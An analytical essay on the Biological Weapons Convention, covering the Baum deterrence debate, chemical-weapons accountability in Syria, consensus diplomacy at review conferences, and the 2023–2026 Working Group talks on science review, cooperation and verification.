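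Nuclear-armed governments would be unlikely to accept such a cut if it left them without a deterrent, so Baum looked for other weapons that could deter an enemy without endangering all of humanity. Non-contagious biological agents, such as anthrax and ricin, were among the options he found most promising. They could threaten large numbers of people, their effects would stay mostly local, and people's dread of them might make the threat more effective. He ruled out contagious agents such as smallpox because they could also cause a global catastrophe.

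Baum had serious reservations about this idea. He counted the biological and chemical treaties "among the greatest successes of the international community" and warned that lifting the stigma on these weapons could encourage more countries and groups to seek them. A population that expected retaliation could also protect itself with masks and vaccines, which would favour whoever attacked first. He concluded that the world might be better off living with the risk of nuclear winter, but that the risk was so large that it might not be.

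The paper and Baum's summary of it in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists provoked a harsh reaction on social media. Edwards (2015) was more measured in his contribution to the Bulletin's debate, *The "false allure" of biological weapons deterrence*. He called the paper a "provocative thought experiment" and said it was not a polemic against the ban. He did not think an argument was invalid because it was unusual, but he found this one unconvincing and thought Baum would need much more than a single paper to support it. He left the technical objections to colleagues and criticised the Bulletin for printing the argument "in a largely unqualified form", without warning non-specialists how far it departed from expert opinion.

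Edwards was more interested in the "almost allergic response" of some commentators. He observed that the question of why biological weapons should be prohibited had often "taken a back seat" to the question of how. He found this understandable, since more than a decade of concern about terrorists and pariah states had added to the stigma. But he saw a danger in it, because the qualities that make the weapons abominable may be part of their appeal. Telling people only that the weapons are horrifying does not explain why they would make a bad deterrent.

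Edwards's reply does not give that reason either. He thought pursuing Baum's idea would be valuable only for making other experts restate the case against biological weapons, and several did. Gronvall argued that using them as a deterrent would be illegal and would spread weapons that are much easier for countries to acquire than nuclear ones. It would also do nothing about existing nuclear arsenals. Baum was at least partly persuaded. In *Debate Page*, a record of the exchange, he writes that it produced several reasons why non-contagious biological weapons are "not so promising after all", and describes Edwards as a thoughtful participant. Baum also hoped that treaties were robust enough to survive the publication of a new idea.

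The Baum exchange is a small example of the upkeep of the norm, which Edwards and colleagues called "an active process" seven years later. Specialists who had taken the ban for granted had to explain it again, and they changed at least one person's mind. But Baum was an academic open to argument, whereas a defence ministry considering a secret programme would not publish its reasoning for Gronvall to answer.

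It is also unclear how much of governments' restraint comes from the norm. Some objections to biological deterrence are purely practical. A weapon that acts slowly and that a prepared enemy can guard against makes a poor deterrent. If governments avoid biological weapons mainly for reasons like these, a technical advance could remove the reasons, and restraint would then depend much more on the norm.

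### What inspectors could not settle in Syria

Governments can share a norm and still disagree about who has broken it. This happened over Syria, where the weapons were chemical and the relevant treaty, unlike the BWC, had inspectors. In *The politics of international chemical weapon justice*, Edwards and Cacciatori (2018) examine efforts between 2011 and 2017 to hold the perpetrators of chemical attacks to account. Almost every government condemned the attacks, but Edwards and Cacciatori argue that states disagreed about what justice was for and how to pursue it, and that their efforts became entangled with chemical disarmament, attempts to end the conflict and the war itself.

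Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up most of its chemical weapons capability, but chemical attacks continued. An OPCW fact-finding mission confirmed several chlorine attacks between 2014 and 2018 and the use of a nerve agent at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. The Joint Investigative Mechanism, a separate body run by the OPCW and the UN, was responsible for identifying the attackers. It had blamed the Syrian armed forces for three attacks by 28 February 2017, when Russia and China vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have imposed sanctions, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2017). Late that year Russia also vetoed the mechanism's renewal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Responses to Violations of the Norm Against Chemical Weapons*.

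Western governments also had to weigh pressing harder for punishment against the risk of losing access to Syria. The Century Foundation reported during the dispute that some of them seemed to fear a major clash would weaken the inspections in place there since 2013. This illustrates the entanglement that Edwards and Cacciatori describe, since the same inspectors were helping to disarm Syria and providing evidence against it.

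Their study ends before the OPCW began attributing attacks itself. In April 2020 it directly blamed a government, Syria's, for chemical attacks for the first time, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Breakthrough against chemical weapons* (2020). Two years later, Edwards and colleagues noted that Russia and Syria still denied that Syria had ever used chemical weapons.

Inspectors in Syria helped dismantle an arsenal and documented attacks that might otherwise have remained rumours, but they could not make Russia accept their findings. A verification system for the BWC would face the same obstacle, because a state that suspects a breach takes its complaint to the Security Council, where Russia and the other four permanent members each have a veto. Biological evidence might be even easier to dispute. As Baum points out, the effects of a biological attack appear only after a delay,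 so the attacker may stay anonymous or make another country look guilty.

Edwards and colleagues conclude that there is "no single pathway to justice" for the Syrian attacks. They recommend that groups of willing states support a range of investigations, archives and criminal proceedings, so that one veto cannot end them all. States could take the same approach after a biological attack, but any prosecution would depend on samples and testimony that investigators gathered early, most likely through the Secretary-General's mechanism.

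## What can diplomats agree at review conferences?

BWC review conferences decide by consensus, so every new institution, budget or reporting form needs the agreement of governments that distrust one another. Willing governments can investigate and prosecute a chemical attack without Russia's agreement, but they need it to change the BWC. Since 1975, governments have agreed at review conferences to several useful additions, nearly all of them small.

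### Three periods and four rounds of meetings

Edwards and colleagues divide the treaty's history into three periods, drawing on the arms control scholar Jez Littlewood. During the Cold War, from 1975 to 1990, the treaty "largely languished" amid accusations of cheating. Even so, states created the confidence-building measures and began using review conferences to record new areas of agreement. Between 1991 and 2001, the protocol talks failed, revelations emerged about past weapons programmes, and concern about terrorists grew. The third period began with the crisis that followed the talks, and its main product was the intersessional process.

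| Round | Years | What it produced, according to Edwards and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2003–2005 | Mainly a "rescue mission" to keep governments talking |
| Second | 2007–2010 | An attempt to revitalise the treaty, with the formal establishment of the secretariat as a key gain |
| Third | 2012–2015 | Broad agreement that the treaty mattered and needed developing, but not on practical steps |
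| Fourth | 2018–2021 | Expert meetings on five themes, with no clear result when the paper appeared |

Two of these dates correct the 2022 paper. It dates the first round from 2000, but also says that states agreed at the 2002 review conference to hold these meetings. It dates the fourth from 2017, when governments were still negotiating its programme. The 2016 review conference had failed to agree on one and left the task to the 2017 Meeting of States Parties, which adopted a programme for 2018 to 2020, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The pandemic pushed the last meetings into 2021.

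The paper's figure for the secretariat's annual budget, "1.4M Euro (1M dollars)", also looks wrong. States set the budget in 2011, when a euro was worth about $1.40, so the two currencies are probably swapped. Either way, the secretariat had little money. Many governments wanted to expand the secretariat in 2016, but the conference could not agree and the budget stayed essentially the same.

### What the 2022 paper got right

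Edwards and colleagues expected verification to feature most prominently at the Ninth Review Conference, followed by Article X and export controls. Both subjects had always divided states, and they hoped progress on other issues would not depend on them. They thought progress was more likely on science review and the secretariat's resources, and expected modest progress on national laws and on helping a country after an attack.

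The journal accepted the paper on 7 February 2022, and Russia invaded Ukraine later that month. Russia also accused the United States and Ukraine of military biological work on Ukrainian territory, which both countries deny. In *Ninth Review Conference of the Biological Weapons Convention*, Klein, Hobson and Sundaram (2023) recall fears that the war and the allegations would overshadow the meeting. In October 2026 a Russian diplomat told a UN committee that Moscow was still waiting for American answers about the allegations, according to the state outlet RT's *МИД* (2026).

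Some of the paper's expectations proved accurate. Verification returned to the agenda, and the secretariat gained a post. Governments also renewed its mandate and agreed to keep meeting between conferences, which Klein and colleagues call the "bare minimum" for the treaty to keep operating.

The paper's forecast for science review was too optimistic. The conference agreed in principle on mechanisms for science review and for international cooperation under Article X, but asked the new Working Group to work out how to establish both. Science review, supposedly an easier subject, therefore got no further than cooperation, one of the hardest. The conference also referred national laws and assistance after an attack to the Working Group.

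The 2022 conference also failed to agree on its customary article-by-article review, in which states record how they understand each part of the treaty. Understandings from earlier conferences remain on record, but no new ones were added. The paper had not predicted this failure, which was a serious loss because the treaty has developed largely through such understandings.

The hope of keeping the easier subjects separate from the divisive ones largely failed. States gave all seven topics to one group, which has to adopt a single report by consensus. They also treated the two mechanisms as a pair, and by 2026 delegates were rearranging paragraphs so that the two decisions mirrored each other. This lets governments trade concessions on one mechanism for concessions on the other, but a dispute over exports can also hold up scientific advice.

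### Agreement by deletion or deferral

Klein and colleagues wrote their report after a workshop in Cambridge in April 2023, where 19 experts discussed the conference's results. Edwards and Guthrie both attended, but neither is an author. Klein and colleagues write that the consensus rule leads to two main outcomes, consensus by deletion and consensus by deferral.

When delegates can't agree on a passage, they can remove it from the final document or defer the subject to a later meeting. If they remove it, later readers may assume the subject did not matter, when in fact governments cared about it too much to compromise. The loss of the article-by-article review is a large example. Deferral looks less harmful because the subject survives, but it fills the next meeting's agenda with problems the previous one could not solve. The conference deferred the programme of meetings in 2016 and almost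 everything of substance in 2022.

Negotiators can also get past a disagreement by reusing wording that governments have already accepted. In August 2026 the Working Group agreed on a paragraph about restrictions on transfers of materials and technology after its drafters added a reference to the understandings of earlier review conferences. This let governments agree without giving up their positions, but they gained little. Reusing old wording can also preserve its faults. The 2011 and 2016 conferences encouraged states to report "at least biannually" on cooperation, which in English can mean twice a year or every two years. Delegates had to check the text in the other five official languages to confirm that it meant every two years.

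Some governments defend the consensus rule as the basis of multilateral diplomacy, and it does protect small states from being outvoted on obligations they will have to carry out. Others object that it gives every country a veto. That veto extends to the secretariat, because the Implementation Support Unit, unlike the OPCW, can continue only if states agree to renew its mandate.

James Revill has described the treaty's development as "muddling through", a phrase the political scientist Charles Lindblom popularised in 1959 for policymaking by small adjustments to what already exists. The description fits the BWC well, because governments added the annual reports, the expert meetings and the secretariat when they could agree on each, without designing them as a system. By this standard, a conference that only defers a problem may still be useful, because it keeps the subject under discussion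 until circumstances improve, as happened with verification, which came back after two decades.

But muddling through depends on keeping each small gain when a larger plan fails. The Working Group has instead made its separate agreements depend on every government accepting the whole report.

### The Working Group, 2023 to 2026

The Ninth Review Conference gave the group only 60 days of substantive discussion over four years to cover seven subjects, and encouraged it to finish by the end of 2025. The sixth session, in August 2025, set aside two days for science and two for compliance and verification, according to the timetable in *2nd meeting 6th session of working* (2025). Delegates received a first collated text at that session. They missed the 2025 target and scheduled an extra week in February 2026, taking the days from the August session.

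The chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, has tracked progress by highlighting the draft in green where delegates have agreed formally and in yellow where they have agreed informally. About 60 per cent of the text was highlighted at the start of the February session, 75 per cent at the end of it, and 93.5 per cent by the end of August. Because these percentages are based on word counts, they are a poor guide to difficulty, and Meyer warned in February that what remained "may be the most difficult parts".

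Under the draft, a large Review Group of experts would examine the science and report to states parties every year. A smaller Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts, funded from states' regular contributions, would work alongside it. This design is a version of the hybrid that Revill and colleagues encouraged states to explore. Temporary groups could take up particular topics at 60 days' notice, or sooner if their members agreed. Annual reporting would address the old complaint that science moves too fast for conferences held every five years.

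In August, delegates still disagreed about how far the consensus rule should apply to the new bodies. Some wanted it to cover the scientists' reports, though many of these delegates would accept a report that recorded the experts' differing views. Guthrie warned that tight reporting rules could hinder scientific advice, because experts often know things that the people asking the questions have not thought of.

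The cooperation mechanism would have a small steering group, a wider advisory group and a trust fund. India recalled that states' regular contributions were originally meant to finance the fund, and that negotiators had made contributions voluntary in search of consensus. The United States objected to accepting money from anyone other than states parties. That restriction would exclude the European Union, and the Netherlands said it was unlikely to contribute separately if the EU could not. Agreement on export controls for materials and technology remained harder still, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative describes these controls as deeply contested.

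The draft would defer verification again by having the 2027 conference set up another working group, open to all states parties but with a narrower task. In February, the United States wanted the group to concentrate on Articles I and II, which contain the ban and the duty to destroy existing weapons. Other governments wanted it to cover more of the treaty, and some wanted to include Article X. In August, delegates settled most of the wording on the group's topics by borrowing from Article I, but they had not resolved whether any eventual measures should be legally binding.

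Guthrie wrote in February that "just a few delegations" were holding up progress. In his August reports for CBW Events, he named Iran and Russia as the two countries that had raised objections in recent sessions. Their ministers had met a week earlier and promised closer cooperation in several forums, including the BWC. Guthrie, who has followed the talks more closely than almost anyone, bases his view that most delegations support the package on what they say in meetings and on private conversations.

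His daily reports, however, also show the United States objecting alone, so no single bloc explains the delay. It was the only delegation to reject a compromise on geographical and gender balance among the scientific experts, and the only one to speak against a wider pool of donors. It also proposed deleting a reference to the Tianjin Guidelines, which Edwards and colleagues had wanted states to implement in full. Iran would only "take note" of the guidelines, while China said it had already given up "endorse" and could accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge".

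The August session began badly. In the formal meeting, delegations refused to accept passages they had agreed to informally. The pace picked up on the second day, and on the third Meyer moved most of the work into small groups, each covering related issues. The groups settled more of the text, but several met at once, so delegations with only one person available could not attend them all.

Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the 2022 conference, warned on his last working day in Geneva that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". He thought states would then return to where they had been in 2021, because they would not repeat the exercise. Guthrie struggled to see what the Tenth Review Conference could achieve after such a failure. He also heard individual delegates wonder whether a different forum might work better, and he thought the 1925 Geneva Protocol would be the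 obvious choice. The Protocol has no equivalent of Article X, so using it would avoid that argument. It could cover investigations of alleged use, but not the secret development and stockpiling that the BWC bans.

The final session opened on 7 December 2026. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to reach consensus on the report that week, so that the review conference could receive it in 2027 and states could act on it without delay, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. The Meeting of States Parties, from 14 to 16 December, is due to set the review conference's dates.

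Even if states agreed on a report, they would still face practical problems. The science mechanism's chair is supposed to compile a list of committee members for the review conference to approve, but the mechanism will not exist until that conference creates it. States would need a one-off arrangement to start it. Meyer has warned that if the 2027 conference only begins a process, states might have to wait until the Eleventh Review Conference, in 2032, to implement the results.

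### Help from outside the conference room

Diplomats change posts every few years and take much of what they have learned about the treaty with them. Before the 2022 conference, several organisations taught officials how scientific advice works. Guthrie estimated that by February 2026 perhaps only a handful of the people negotiating the science mechanism had received that training.

Academics and campaigners often stay much longer than diplomats. Edwards and colleagues note that some individuals and research centres have worked on these weapons since the late 1960s. They credit civil society with helping to define problems, set the agenda and supply expertise, and note that it can address BWC meetings. They also quote a description of this community as "Western, expert, technical, and quiet". Such a community is well suited to briefing diplomats but less suited to putting public pressure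 on governments, and it leaves out much of the world.

Participants at the Cambridge workshop advised outside experts to build relationships over time, since governments have largely settled their positions before a review conference opens. But they said access often depends on already knowing the right official, so governments may hear mainly from the "usual suspects". They also said many biologists do not see the BWC as relevant to them, and some may avoid it for fear of implying that their own research is dangerous.

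In a 2022 submission to the Cabinet Office, Hobson and colleagues proposed a national body to connect the British government with scientists, companies and civil society. Hobson led the submission, and Edwards and nine others contributed equally. A parliamentary committee had recommended a national biosecurity centre, but the government rejected the recommendation. The committee's proposal concentrated on laboratory safety, disease surveillance and national risk assessment, while Hobson and colleagues put more weight on outside participation, education and the continuing assessment of new biotechnology.

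They suggested that the body have five parts: a steering committee, an administrative and reporting body, a working group on assessment strategy, further working groups on emerging technologies, and an office for industry and research. Its first tasks would include encouraging security assessment of research projects from beginning to end. It would also run regular exercises to spot important developments early. Some of the authors had already used this method 26 times, on subjects ranging from bioengineering to invasive species.

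The proposal addresses a real gap, as the workshop report a year later still found no formal structure of responsibilities in Britain's biological security strategy. A permanent body could brief each new diplomat and give British negotiators a steadier supply of scientific advice. But the submission gives no budget, and it would have one organisation develop policy, coordinate its implementation and foster oversight of it, so that body could end up judging its own work. Several authors also work in fields the proposal would support, such as biosecurity education. They may still be right, but a government would want a second opinion on the cost.

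Edwards does some of this connecting himself. He leads the CBR Cohort, an annual event for UK experts on preventing and responding to chemical, biological and radiological threats, according to *Dr Brett Edwards*, his contributor profile at RUSI, a London defence think tank.
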